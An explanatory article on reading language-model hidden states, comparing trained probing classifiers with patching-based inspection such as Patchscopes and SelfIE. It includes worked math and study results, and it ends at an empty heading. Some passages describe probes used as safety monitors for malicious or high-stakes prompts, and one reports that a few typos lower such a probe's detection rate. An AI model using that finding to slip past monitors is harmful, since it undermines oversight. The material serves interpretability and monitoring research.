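# Patching-based inspection and probing classifiers compared

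## Hidden states and two ways of reading them

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes which piece of text is likely to come next. In the process, it produces many intermediate results, which are long lists of numbers that researchers call hidden states (or activations, or representations). Researchers have to interpret these numbers to learn what information the model has computed about its input beyond what it writes, but they can't do so just by looking at them.

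Probing classifiers and patching-based inspection both turn a hidden state into something a person can understand. In probing, a researcher trains a small classifier, called a probe, on labeled hidden states, then uses it to label new ones. In patching-based inspection, the researcher copies the hidden state into a second prompt, and a language model, often the same one, continues that prompt in words. Researchers often use both methods to look for the same information in the same hidden state, and the results do not always agree.

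### What a transformer computes

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers of fixed length) for each one. These vectors pass through a stack of layers, each of which computes a new vector for every token from the previous layer's vectors. The hidden state $h_i^{\ell}$ is the vector for the token at position $i$ after layer $\ell$. The largest version of OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 has 48 layers and vectors of 1,600 numbers, so a ten-token sentence produces 480 hidden states.

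Each layer has two parts. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research into the internals of neural networks, write the computation as follows, leaving out a normalisation step:

$$\tilde{h}^{\ell} = h^{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}^{\ell}(h^{\ell-1}), \qquad h^{\ell} = \tilde{h}^{\ell} + \mathrm{MLP}^{\ell}(\tilde{h}^{\ell})$$

Attention (Attn) moves information between positions by taking, for each token, a weighted mix of what the vectors at that position and earlier ones contain. The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) is a small network that transforms what is already at each position separately, and several studies link it to the recall of facts. The plus signs mean that each part adds to the vector rather than replacing it, so a hidden state is the token's initial vector plus everything the layers so far have contributed. After the last layer, the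 model multiplies the state at the final position by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which gives one score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities for the next token.

The state at a token can therefore hold information about much more than that token. In the phrase "United States", for example, the input vector for "States" contains nothing about the word before it. Attention then brings in information from "United", and some layers later the state at "States" can represent the country. These models attend only to the current and earlier tokens, so the whole name is first available at its last token, which is where researchers usually read the state.

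### One hidden state, two readings

Suppose a researcher runs a model on a sentence that mentions the United States, saves the hidden state at "States" from a middle layer, and wants to know whether the country's largest city can be read from that state. The sentence need not mention New York.

To train a probe, the researcher collects sentences that name various countries, saves the hidden state at the last token of each name, and labels each state with that country's largest city. Training fits a matrix $W$ and a vector $b$. For a new state $h$, the probe computes $\mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)$, which gives a probability for each city used as a label, and returns the most probable city. If New York City was not among the labels, the probe cannot return it for any hidden state.

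Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) introduced the other procedure in *Patchscopes*, a general framework for inspections of this kind. They call each configuration a Patchscope. They run the model on a second prompt, "The largest city in x". At a chosen layer, they replace the vector at "x" with the vector saved from "States", then let the model continue the text. The reading succeeds if "New York City" appears in the continuation. The second prompt (the target prompt) names no country, so the information identifying the United States must have come from the first (the source prompt) through that one vector.

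In *Patchscopes*, a blog post that accompanies the paper, Caciularu and Ghandeharioun (2024) switch to a new question by changing the target prompt to "The official currency of x" and read off the country's currency. A probe for currencies, by contrast, needs new labels and a new round of training.

The target prompt can also be open-ended. Ghandeharioun and colleagues gave Vicuna 13B, an openly available chat model, a few examples of names followed by short descriptions, then patched in the state at the end of "Diana, Princess of Wales". With states from the first two layers, the model wrote "Country in the United Kingdom", which describes only "Wales". With the state from layer 4 it described a title that queens hold, with layer 5 the title of the Prince of Wales's wife, and with layer 6 Diana herself. A label set drawn up in advance would probably not contain those intermediate answers.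 However, a probe outputs a class with a score, so a researcher can tally ten thousand results without reading any of them, while free text needs a rule for deciding which answers count as right.

### Decodable, simply encoded, used

When both procedures return New York City, the claim that the model "represents" the largest city of the United States at this layer can mean at least three things. Evidence for one of these meanings may not be evidence for another.

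The weakest claim is that the information is *decodable*, meaning that some procedure recovers it from the hidden state. The procedure may supply much of that information itself. Suppose a state identifies a country and contains nothing else. A probe with suitable training examples can still learn to match the country to its largest city. An interpreter model (the model that receives the state and writes the answer) may have the fact stored in its own weights, and its remaining layers can supply it. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that the computation after the patch can add information, so a correct answer does not guarantee that the state stored all of it. Their set-up does exclude any further information from the source prompt. Barez and colleagues similarly distinguish, for probes, between a property that is computable from a state and one that the state encodes.

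A stronger claim is that the state encodes the information *in a simple form*, one that a very simple reader can pick up. The reason to care about form goes back to Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, who worked on image recognition. They start from a theorem of information theory, the data processing inequality. If $Z$ depends on $X$ only by way of $Y$, then

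$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one variable tells us about another. Applied to a network, the theorem means that a layer can never hold more information about the input than the layer below it. And yet, when Alain and Bengio trained a linear classifier on each of a series of layers in ResNet-50, a well-known image network, the classifiers did better the deeper they went. The error fell from 99% on the raw input to 31% at the last block. The deeper layers had no new information to offer. They had put what was there into a more convenient form. Alain and Bengio illustrate the point with a photograph of a lion and a hex dump, the same kind of data as a page of raw computer code: a person can act in time on only one of them.

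For language models the lesson is that decodability in the widest sense comes almost free. The raw text "United States" already settles what the largest city is, for any reader with an atlas. (The inequality covers a layer as a whole. A single token's vector can gain information from one layer to the next, because attention fetches it from other positions, and this is what happens at "States".)

Many researchers take "simple form" to mean *linear*. Under the linear representation hypothesis, as Barez and colleagues state it, a concept corresponds to a direction $\phi$ in the space of hidden states, and the projection $\phi^{\top}h$ approximately measures how strongly the concept is present in a hidden state $h$. The strong version of the hypothesis covers all concepts and the weak version only some, and neither has a rigorous proof.

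A linear probe tests this claim fairly directly, since it can only compute a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector. A patched state usually goes through many nonlinear layers before the model produces any text. Ghandeharioun and colleagues count that as an advantage, because the model's nonlinearities can capture relations that a linear probe would miss. They are right when the question is whether the information is recoverable at all, but the same nonlinearities make it harder to tell how the state stores that information.

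The third claim is that the model *uses* the information, meaning that its later computation, and ultimately its output, depends on it. In *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, Belinkov (2021) regards the failure to establish this as a main limitation of probing. Researchers train the probe separately, after the model, and its accuracy shows a correlation between states and labels, not whether the property plays any part in the model's predictions. Barez and colleagues point out that a state can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses. In "The United States won the relay", the largest city has no obvious bearing on the next word, but either way of reading the state might still produce "New York City". To show that the model uses the information, researchers have to intervene by changing or removing it in the state and checking whether the output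 changes.

A linear probe may find a direction that no later computation uses, and the later layers, being nonlinear, may rely on information that no linear probe can find. A probe's failure to find a property is therefore weak evidence that the hidden state lacks it. Belinkov quotes early studies that took low probe accuracy to mean that the property was absent, though the probe may just have been too weak. He also complains that the literature uses words like "quality", "readability" and "usability" without defining them.

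### Patching to decode and patching to locate

The word "patching" is confusing because it had an established use before anyone read hidden states this way. In *activation patching*, a researcher tries to locate the state responsible for an output. Suppose a model completes "The largest city in France is" with Paris and "The largest city in Japan is" with Tokyo. The researcher saves the state at "Japan" from, say, layer 10, runs the French prompt again, and overwrites the state at "France" with the saved one. If the model now answers Tokyo, the state at that position and layer carries something the answer depends on. If it still answers Paris, the researcher tries another layer or token. Repeating this across the network maps where the relevant information is.

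A patching-based inspection uses the same operation as activation patching, replacing one vector with another in the middle of a run, but for a different purpose. In activation patching, the second prompt is typically a variant of the first, and the researcher wants to know whether the behaviour changes. In an inspection, the second prompt is written so that the model will put the content of the state into words. Ghandeharioun and colleagues call it "myopic" to use patching for localisation alone, and they claim to be the first to use it for decoding in a configurable and expressive way. Their framework also covers activation patching, which makes the terminology confusing.

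An inspection intervenes on the run of the target prompt, so it does not provide the same causal evidence as activation patching. If inserting the state from "States" makes the interpreter model write "New York City", then the inserted vector influenced that text. This does not show whether the inspected model used the same information while it processed the original sentence, because the inspection did not change the run on that sentence.

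### From classifier probes to Patchscopes

Belinkov traces probing to two 2015 studies, by Köhn and by Gupta and colleagues, which trained classifiers on static word embeddings (fixed vectors, one per word regardless of context) to predict grammatical and semantic properties. In 2016 Shi, Padhi and Knight did the same with the hidden states of a translation system, to see how much syntax it had learned without being explicitly taught. Alain and Bengio proposed the idea for image networks in the same year and called their linear classifiers "probes". They compared these to thermometers, placed at many points in the network to measure it without affecting it. By 2017 several groups were probing sentence representations, and the method was close to its present form.

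The logit lens appeared in 2020, in a pseudonymous blog post about GPT-2, and does without a trained classifier. It takes the step that a transformer performs at the very end, multiplication by the unembedding matrix, and applies it to a state from an intermediate layer:

$$p_i^{\ell} = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U h_i^{\ell})$$

The result is a probability for every token in the vocabulary, roughly what the model would predict if it stopped at layer $\ell$. Over successive layers, a broad spread of candidates often narrows to the final prediction. The method depends on intermediate states having much the same format as final ones, and often they do not. Goswami and Bompilwar (2024), in *Lenses*, a chapter from a university course on neural networks, report that it worked poorly on some other models, including BLOOM and a small version of OPT. A refinement called the tuned lens learns a correction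 for each layer. Both lenses are mainly useful for finding which token the model would predict next. Applied to "States", they would tend to produce words that could follow it in the sentence, which does not help someone looking for the largest city.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues treat the logit lens as a special case of their framework, in which the researcher moves a state straight to the last layer. Inserting the state at an earlier layer of a different prompt lets the model compute an answer and write more than one token. Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024), in *SelfIE*, developed much the same method at about the same time. They insert the hidden state at a placeholder in an interpretation prompt, followed by a request such as "Please repeat the previous message". This can work even when the state comes from a different layer than the one where they insert it. They hypothesize that states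 from different layers may share a common format because every layer adds to the same running sum.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues object that probing needs supervised training and classes specified in advance, which makes it hard to apply when there are very many classes or when not all of them are known. Chen and colleagues make the same objection, and both groups present their methods as answers to it. Goswami and Bompilwar add that a researcher has to train a separate probe for every layer.

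The complaint seems fair about the answers, but less so about the questions. Whoever writes the prompt "The largest city in x" still has to assume that the state stands for a place, much as someone drawing up a list of cities would. The labels that make probing laborious also let the researcher check the probe against labelled examples it has not seen. Goswami observes that when a patched prompt produces nonsense, it can be hard to tell whether the fault lies with the inspected model, the interpreter model or the wording of the prompt.

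## Training a probe: labels, layers and data

A probe is trained on labelled examples, and most of the work of building one is choosing them. Belinkov points out that the probe's score depends on the kind of classifier, the texts and the labels as well as the hidden states. A researcher can raise or lower the score at every step without changing the inspected model.

Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) went through the whole procedure in *Structured but Silent*. An assistant that can search the web or make bookings has to work out what a request calls for before it picks a tool. They tested whether linear probes could read this need from the hidden state before the model writes anything. The main model they inspected, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers.

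### Labels and texts

Choo and colleagues broke the question into three properties with two labels each: whether the request needs outside information, whether it needs processing such as arithmetic, and whether carrying it out changes something, as a booking does. They labeled borderline cases by the literal verb, so "find a hotel" counts as changing nothing, even though the user may well want to book the hotel next. Without a rule like this, similar requests would carry different labels, and no probe could match all the labels.

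A label set can also make finer distinctions than the data will support. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) describes probes for pairs of emotions, which distinguished "lonely" from "furious" 98.8% of the time but "afraid" from "terrified" only 60.3%. Guessing would give about 50%.

A probe is trained to separate the classes, and it may do so using a property other than the one the researcher had in mind. If every booking request concerned hotels and every other request concerned chemistry, a probe that detected hotels would classify every request correctly. Half of Choo and colleagues' 1,600 training requests therefore come in groups of eight that share a scenario, with one request for each combination of labels, so that the topic gives little clue to the label.

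McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, had the same trouble with single words. They trained probes to recognise "high-stakes" conversations, ones that might lead to significant harm, using examples written by GPT-4o. Their first attempts relied on a few telltale words, so they discarded examples that a simple word-counting classifier could sort by words such as "minor". Even so, the finished probe flagged a question about fetching a food delivery through an emergency exit until they deleted the word "emergency". GPT-4o also labelled the examples, so the probe may have learned GPT-4o's idea of high stakes, although human annotators largely agreed with its labels.

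### Which token and which layer

Choo and colleagues ran each request through the model once and saved the hidden state of the last prompt token at every layer. Researchers usually choose that token because it is the only one that can draw on the whole text. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) also used it in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, where they trained probes on 113 two-class datasets.

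It works less well when the evidence lies scattered through a long conversation. McKenzie and colleagues found that a last-token probe did consistently poorly at spotting high stakes, and that probes combining all the tokens did better. The simplest of these averages the probe's score over all $n$ tokens:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w^{\top}h_i$$

where $h_i$ is the hidden state at token $i$ and $w$ the probe's weights. An average, however, dilutes one harmful sentence in a long document. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, a study from Google DeepMind, got better results on long inputs by taking the highest-scoring tokens instead. The maximum has its own weakness, since a single alarming word can decide the result.

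Researchers can't tell in advance which layer will work best, so they usually train a probe on each layer and compare the results. In Choo and colleagues' study, the best layers were 14 for outside information, 7 for processing and 16 for changes to the world. Comparing 32 layers also makes it more likely that one will score well by chance. Researchers can avoid reporting an inflated score by choosing the layer on one set of examples and reporting its score on another.

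### Splitting the data

Researchers split the examples into a training set for fitting the probe, a validation set for choices such as the layer, and a test set that they don't use until the end. *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations* (2026) gives a typical split of 70%, 15% and 15%, with each label in the same proportion in all three sets. The paper notes that its choice of layer was not fully separate from the held-out data, so it does not present its scores as unbiased estimates of how well the best layer generalises.

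When examples come in groups, a random split can put two versions of one request on opposite sides, and the probe can then classify the second correctly by matching it to the first. Choo and colleagues kept all eight requests of a family on the same side of the split and reserved five of their 25 subject domains for testing. Researchers also usually rescale each of the 4,096 numbers to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. According to *Cosine Misleads* (2026), without rescaling, a probe's accuracy would reflect the overall size of the hidden states more than their content. The means and standard deviations should come from the training set only, so that the test data don't influence the probe.

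### Fitting the classifier

For a property with two labels, 1 and 0, the standard linear probe is logistic regression. It turns a hidden state $h$ into a probability $p$ that the label is 1:

$$p = \sigma(w^{\top}h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The vector $w$ holds one weight for each number in $h$, and $b$, the bias, is a single number. Multiplying each number by its weight, adding up the products and adding $b$ gives a score, which $\sigma$ squeezes into the range from 0 to 1. A score of 0 becomes a probability of 0.5. Training looks for the $w$ and $b$ that minimise

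$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl[y_i\log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\bigr] + \alpha\lVert w\rVert^2$$

where $N$ is the number of training examples, $y_i$ the label of example $i$ and $p_i$ the probe's probability for it. The sum is small when the probe gives high probability to the right labels. The last term penalises large weights, and the researcher sets its strength $\alpha$. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) applies this formula to the state at the end of a sentence.

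Suppose hidden states had only two numbers, and the property was whether a country lies in Europe. France has the state $(3,0)$ and Spain $(1,2)$, both with label 1. Japan has $(-1,2)$ and Peru $(-1,0)$, both with label 0. Start with all weights at zero and no penalty. Every country then gets a probability of 0.5, and the loss is $\log 2 \approx 0.693$. The gradient, which gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, is the average of $(p_i - y_i)h_i$:

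$$\frac{1}{4}\left[-0.5\binom{3}{0}-0.5\binom{1}{2}+0.5\binom{-1}{2}+0.5\binom{-1}{0}\right]=\binom{-0.75}{0}$$

The gradient for $b$ is 0. One step of size 1 against the gradient gives $w=(0.75,\,0)$ and $b=0$. France now scores $0.75\times 3=2.25$, which gives a probability of 0.90. Spain's probability is 0.68, Japan and Peru are at 0.32 each, and the loss has fallen to 0.315. The second number in the state takes the same values in both classes, so its weight is 0. A new country with the state $(2,1)$ scores 1.5, and the probe gives it a probability of 0.82 of being in Europe.

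With $K$ labels, the probe has a weight vector $w_k$ and a bias $b_k$ for each label $k$, and takes the softmax of the $K$ scores:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{w_k^{\top}h+b_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{w_j^{\top}h+b_j}}$$

A probe for three cities might have the weights $(1,0)$ for Paris, $(0,1)$ for Tokyo and $(-1,0)$ for Lima, and no biases. The state $(2,1)$ then scores 2, 1 and $-2$, which gives probabilities of 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01. These add up to 1 for any state, so the probe would divide all the probability among Paris, Tokyo and Lima even if the state came from a sentence about Kenya.

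### More weights than examples

For a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, a two-class probe has 4,097 parameters: 4,096 weights and a bias. A softmax probe has that many for each label, so ten cities need 40,970. With 40 labelled examples, requiring a two-class probe to give each example a particular score sets up 40 equations with 4,097 unknowns. As long as the examples are not redundant, these equations have infinitely many solutions whatever the labels are, even if they are random. Perfect accuracy on the training set is therefore no evidence about the hidden states, and two probes that agree on all 40 examples may disagree on the next one. Control tasks deliberately use random labels to check for this problem.

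The penalty on large weights, known as L2 regularisation, selects one solution. Without it, the weights in the two-number example would keep growing, because multiplying $w$ by ten cuts the loss from 0.315 to about 0.0004, and multiplying it again cuts the loss further. With the penalty, increasing the weights eventually adds more to the penalty than it takes off the loss.

The penalty also removes any part of the weights that the training data don't determine. Any $w$ is the sum of a combination of the 40 training states and a part at right angles to all of them. The second part has no effect on any training score but makes $\lVert w\rVert^2$ larger, so it is zero at the minimum. The fitted weights therefore lie in a space of at most 40 dimensions, not 4,096. The probe ignores directions in which the training examples offer no evidence, but it may still pick out the wrong property. If $\alpha$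 is too large, the probe gives nearly the same answer for everything, and if it is too small, the probe fits accidents of the sample, so researchers normally try several values on the validation set.

A non-linear probe, usually a small MLP, can draw curved boundaries between classes, but it has far more parameters to fit. One with 100 hidden units on a 4,096-number state has about 410,000. The extra flexibility often helps little. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) reports no difference between linear probes and two-layer MLPs. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), which uses hidden states to predict whether a model will solve a problem, reports mostly similar results, with one exception. For a reasoning model at its highest effort setting, an MLP reached an AUROC of 0.76 where a linear probe reached 0.64 (AUROC measures how well a probe ranks examples, where 0.5 is chance and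 1 is perfect). On a related task with the same kind of model, the MLP did worse than the linear probe. A linear probe is the sensible default when labels are few, and a large gap in favour of an MLP suggests that the information is present in a less simple form.

### Accuracy and AUROC

Choo and colleagues tested their probes on 920 new requests. Accuracy was 97.3% for both outside information and processing, and 99.2% for changes to the world. The probes got all three right for 94.0% of requests. Accuracy is easy to interpret here because each label was equally common. If only 5% of requests had been bookings, a probe that never predicted a booking would have been 95% accurate without detecting any bookings.

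Kantamneni and colleagues explain AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) as the chance that the probe gives a higher score to an example with the property than to one without it. AUROC does not depend on how common the property is or on the cutoff score the researcher chooses to separate yes from no.

Using the probe requires choosing a threshold, and a probe with a high AUROC can still perform poorly at that threshold. McKenzie and colleagues report a mean AUROC above 0.91, but at a 1% false positive rate their best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes conversations. If one conversation in a thousand were high-stakes, that probe would correctly flag 43 conversations and wrongly flag about 1,000 in every 100,000.

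In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) trained a last-token probe to detect malicious prompts, then added about three ordinary typing errors to each message, mostly near the end. AUROC fell only slightly, from 0.998 to 0.993, but detection at a 1% false-alarm rate fell from 97.4% to 85.4%. A typo rotates the hidden state at that token by roughly 50 degrees, and the effect mostly fades within ten tokens, so reading the state a little later avoids most of the damage.

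Imbalanced data can also be useful in training. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, studied cases where positive examples of the property are rare and negative ones plentiful. With one to ten positives, adding hundreds of negatives raised AUROC by about 0.05 over training on equal numbers, both for spam and for dishonest answers. With 50 or more positives, the gain almost vanished. For linear probes, they weighted the loss so that each class counted equally.

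### How many labels a probe needs

Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, measured this directly. He had language models write labelled conversations, trained probes on 10 to 590 of them, and tested the probes on 14 separate datasets. The probes had to detect high-stakes situations, replies that could harm someone, or replies that followed the user's instruction. With Gemma-3-27B-IT as the inspected model and conversations from one of the four generators, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, mean AUROC rose as follows:

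| Training examples | High-stakes situation | Harmful reply | Instruction followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.794 | 0.651 | 0.585 |
| 30 | 0.882 | 0.850 | 0.653 |
| 80 | 0.913 | 0.888 | 0.724 |
| 170 | 0.934 | 0.908 | 0.801 |
| 350 | 0.926 | 0.903 | 0.899 |
| 590 | 0.928 | 0.907 | 0.932 |

The first two probes come close to their best performance with 80 examples, even though they have thousands of weights. The third is still improving at 590. Checkervarty attributes most of the difference to how well training on one kind of example transfers to another. A reply can fail to follow an instruction by refusing it for no reason or by contradicting a document it was meant to rely on, and learning to detect one failure only partly helps a probe detect the other. Within a single kind, all three probes reached half of their eventual gain after about 7 to 11 examples.

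He offers a rule of thumb for how many times more examples a mixed set needs than a set of just one kind:

$$R = 1 + 2(K-1)(1-T)$$

where $K$ is the number of kinds and $T$ the AUROC of a probe trained on one kind and tested on the others. On real conversations, $T$ was 0.59 for the six kinds of instruction-following, which gives $R \approx 5.1$; the measured value was 4.7. Checkervarty puts the rule's accuracy at only a factor of two or three, and three properties are a thin basis for it. Still, it gives a researcher something to measure before paying for more labels. More of the same eventually stops helping in any case. For the emotion probes in *From Encoding to Generation*, going from 80 to 320 examples per emotion added 4.9 percentage points of accuracy, and the last 80 of those added only 0.4.

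### Data unlike the training set

Testing a probe on data from the same sources as its training data overstates how well it works on data from other sources. David and colleagues used 29 datasets and got an AUROC of 0.998 on a random split. When they held out one whole dataset at a time for testing, average AUROC fell to between 0.81 and 0.92 for the five types of probe they tried, and accuracy fell from over 99% to between 77% and 81%.

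*DRIFT* (2026) takes a more favourable view of similar numbers. Its detector of untruthful answers, trained on one dataset and tested on others, mostly scored an AUROC between 0.72 and 0.88 when given only the question. The authors fixed the layer beforehand, because choosing it on the new data would have undermined the test of generalisation. They conclude that what the detector learned does not depend on the dataset, which seems generous for scores near 0.72.

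Probes can also become unreliable when prompt lengths differ between training and use. Kramár and colleagues found that existing types of probe trained on short prompts were unreliable on long ones. Combining tokens in a different way improved the results, but the probes still needed varied training data to generalise broadly. A little data from the intended setting also helps considerably. McKenzie and colleagues saw a clear improvement after adding 32 labelled conversations from the target data to their synthetic ones. A probe meant for new material is better tested on an entire source held out of training, because a random split gives at best an upper estimate of its performance on such material.

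### What a trained probe offers

Once trained, a linear probe takes very little computation to run. The inspected model computes its hidden states anyway, and in a model like Llama 3.1 8B the probe adds only 4,096 multiplications per token to roughly eight billion. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about a million times less computation than monitoring with a separate language model. Kramár and colleagues report a reduction of over 10,000 times, with comparable or better error rates. They got their best results when the probe decided the clear cases and passed the uncertain ones, about 8%, to a language model. Google has since used such probes in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks.

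A probe always gives the same hidden state the same score $p$, so a researcher can compare scores across millions of texts, or set a threshold $\tau$ and flag everything with $p > \tau$. Choosing $\tau$ requires labelled validation data, because the scores are not always reliable as probabilities. For example, the property may be present in more or fewer than 80% of the cases that score 0.8.

A probe's score measures only the distinction its labels define. Adding a "none of these" label lets the probe reject some unfamiliar cases, but that label needs its own training examples, and the probe still can't identify the missing category. McKenzie and colleagues warn that this leaves blind spots in monitoring, because nobody will have trained a probe for a risk that nobody thought of.

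## Setting up a patching-based inspection: prompt, layers and scoring

A patching-based inspection needs no training run, so the researcher's work is to choose the target prompt, the layers and a rule for judging the generated text. Ghandeharioun and colleagues describe an inspection with nine settings. Four identify the hidden state, and the other five, which make up the Patchscope, determine how the interpreter model processes it.

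### The nine settings

The hidden state comes from a source $(S, i, \mathcal{M}, \ell)$:

- $S$ is the source prompt, a text of $n$ tokens.
- $i$ is the position of one token in that text.
- $\mathcal{M}$ is the inspected model, which has $L$ layers.
- $\ell$ is the layer after which the researcher saves the state.

Together these pick out one vector, $h_i^{\ell}$. The Patchscope is $(T, i^*, f, \mathcal{M}^*, \ell^*)$:

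- $T$ is the target prompt, a text of $m$ tokens.
- $i^*$ is the position in $T$ where the saved state will go.
- $f$ is a mapping that converts the saved vector, of length $d$, into one of length $d^*$ that fits the interpreter model.
- $\mathcal{M}^*$ is the interpreter model, which has $L^*$ layers.
- $\ell^*$ is the layer at which the researcher inserts the state.

The intervention itself is a single replacement,

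$$\bar{h}_{i^*}^{\ell^*} \leftarrow f(h_i^{\ell})$$

where the bar marks vectors from the run on the target prompt. In the simplest case the interpreter model is the inspected model and $f$ leaves the vector unchanged.

Suppose a researcher inspects GPT-J, an openly available model with 28 layers, on "The United States won the relay", and wants to read the state at "States" after layer 12. Then $i=3$ and $\ell=12$. The target prompt is "The largest city in x", so $i^*=5$, and the researcher decides to insert the state at layer 6. The inspection then takes five steps:

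1. GPT-J processes the source prompt, and the researcher saves the vector at position 3 after layer 12. The same run produces the states of all the other layers too.
2. The researcher applies $f$, which here changes nothing.
3. GPT-J processes the target prompt up to layer 6. At this point, position 5 holds a vector computed for the letter "x".
4. The researcher overwrites that vector with the saved one, and layers 7 to 28 run as usual. Attention combines the inserted vector with "The largest city in", and the final state at position 5 gives the probabilities for the next token.
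5. GPT-J adds a token to the text and continues from there, up to a limit such as 20 tokens.

The replacement has to stay in place throughout step 5. In their SelfIE method, Chen and colleagues repeat it in every forward pass. Software that stores its results for earlier tokens needs to make the replacement only once to produce the same text.

As a side effect, step 5 also lets the letter "x" influence every new token after the first. The first comes from position 5, where nothing is left of "x" above layer 6. Later tokens pass through all 28 layers, and in layers 1 to 6 they still attend to the vectors computed for "x". With a prompt such as "The capital of X is", even the first new token can be affected, because the word "is" comes after the placeholder.

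If the researcher inserts the state at the last layer, no layers remain to combine it with the target prompt, so the prompt's wording does not affect the next token. The inspection then reduces to the logit lens.

### Three target prompts

Researchers use a *token identity* prompt to find out which token a state stands for. The prompt gives a few examples of repetition, such as "cat->cat; 135->135; hello->hello; ?" in the blog post by Ghandeharioun and colleagues. A model that continues the pattern repeats whatever replaces the question mark. In their illustration, the source prompt begins "Patchscopes is robust. It helps interpret", and they take the state at "It" from layer 4 and insert it at the question mark. The model writes "Patchscopes", which suggests that four layers were enough to resolve the pronoun.

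Researchers use an *attribute extraction* prompt to retrieve one particular fact. They write out a relation and end with the placeholder, as in "The largest city in x" or "The official currency of x". The prompt is *zero-shot*, meaning it contains no worked examples.

An *entity description* prompt sets the form of the answer but not its content. Ghandeharioun and colleagues use three names with short descriptions from Wikipedia. Their prompt begins "Syria: Country in the Middle East, Leonardo DiCaprio: American actor", continues with Samsung in the same form and ends with "x". The model is likely to continue with a description of whatever is represented at "x". A prompt with several worked examples, like this one, is called *few-shot*.

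### Diana, layer by layer

The readouts for "Diana, Princess of Wales" come from this entity description prompt. The source prompt is just the name. For each early layer of Vicuna 13B, Ghandeharioun and colleagues took the state at the name's last token and inserted it at the same layer of the target run.

| Layer | What Vicuna 13B wrote | What the text describes |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | "Country in the United Kingdom" | Wales |
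| 3 | "Country in Europe" | Wales |
| 4 | A title of female sovereigns and queens consort | The title, no particular person |
| 5 | A title of the Prince of Wales's wife | The title, no particular person |
| 6 | Diana, with her dates, her marriage and her humanitarian work | Diana |

At first the vector at "Wales" reflects only that word. As attention adds information from the earlier words, the description expands to include the title and then the person. The last column is the researchers' own interpretation of the texts.

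Suppose someone trained a probe at each layer to recognise famous people, with Diana, Queen Victoria and a hundred others as labels. The probes would probably do badly up to layer 5 and well from layer 6, correctly showing where Diana becomes identifiable. But given a state from layer 2, the probe could still only name people on the list, and its output would not show that the state represented a country.

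A researcher could add "Wales" and "the title Princess of Wales" as labels, but would have to think of them first. Other names pass through stages that are much harder to guess. For "Paris Hilton", Vicuna 13B described a type of pasta at layer 1, apparently because it completed the fragment "ton" as in "rigatoni", then the hotel chain at layers 2 to 4 and the socialite at layers 5 and 6. For "Alexander the Great", Pythia 12B, another open model, described Great Britain, then the Wall Street crash of 1929, and the Greek ruler only at layer 5. Some of these early answers may reflect the interpreter's familiar word associations more than anything the inspected model had computed.

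To see whether the pattern was general, the researchers took the 200 most popular and 200 least popular entities from PopQA, a set of factual questions. They compared each description with the one in Wikipedia using ROUGE-L, a score based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. For Vicuna, the scores rose over the first five layers and then slowly fell, and the least popular entities scored much lower than the most popular ones. Correct descriptions in different words score low on ROUGE-L, but a comparison based on sentence meaning showed similar trends.

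### SelfIE's summary prompt

Chat models can summarise a message, so Chen and colleagues put the hidden state where the message would be. In their standard set-up for LLaMA-2-70B-Chat, the user's message is five placeholder tokens, and the model's reply begins "Sure, I'll summarize your message:". They replace all five placeholders with the same vector at layer 3, whichever layer the vector came from. To ask a narrower question, they change the opening of the reply, for example to offer a choice between two answers.

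In SelfIE the placeholders come before the rest of the prompt, so attention needs several layers to carry the content of the state forward to the last token before the model can use it in an answer. Chen and colleagues varied the insertion layer in a test about objects in a text-based game. Accuracy was generally higher below layer 20 and fell with later insertion, which they suggest is because the information arrives too late. In the prompts that Ghandeharioun and colleagues use, the placeholder is the last token, so attention doesn't have to move the state's content to another position before the model writes its first word.

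The two lenses and the four prompts differ mainly in three settings:

| Method | Target prompt | Insertion layer | Mapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token identity | Examples of repetition | Same as source layer | None |
| Attribute extraction | A relation, then "x" | Each layer in turn | None |
| Entity description | Three described names, then "x" | Same as source layer | None |
| SelfIE | A message to summarise | Layer 3 | None |
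| Logit lens | Irrelevant | Last layer | None |
| Tuned lens | Irrelevant | Last layer | Learned for each source layer |

Chen and colleagues also noticed that the model tends to keep writing once it has described the state. If it produces "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction", the vector may have contained only the mountain, and the rest may simply follow from the words "Mount Everest". They therefore give each word of the output, or more exactly each token $t_i$, a relevancy score:

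$$\mathrm{rel}(t_i) = P(t_i \mid I, t_{<i}, h) - P(t_i \mid I, t_{<i})$$

Here $I$ is the interpretation prompt, $t_{<i}$ is the text written so far and $h$ is the inserted state. The score is how much the insertion changes the token's probability. If "popular" has a probability of 0.30 after "Mount Everest is a" with the state inserted and 0.28 without it, its score is only 0.02, so the word depends very little on the state. A high score means that the token depends on the inserted state, but the fact may still have come from the interpreter's own memory.

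### Token identity against the two lenses

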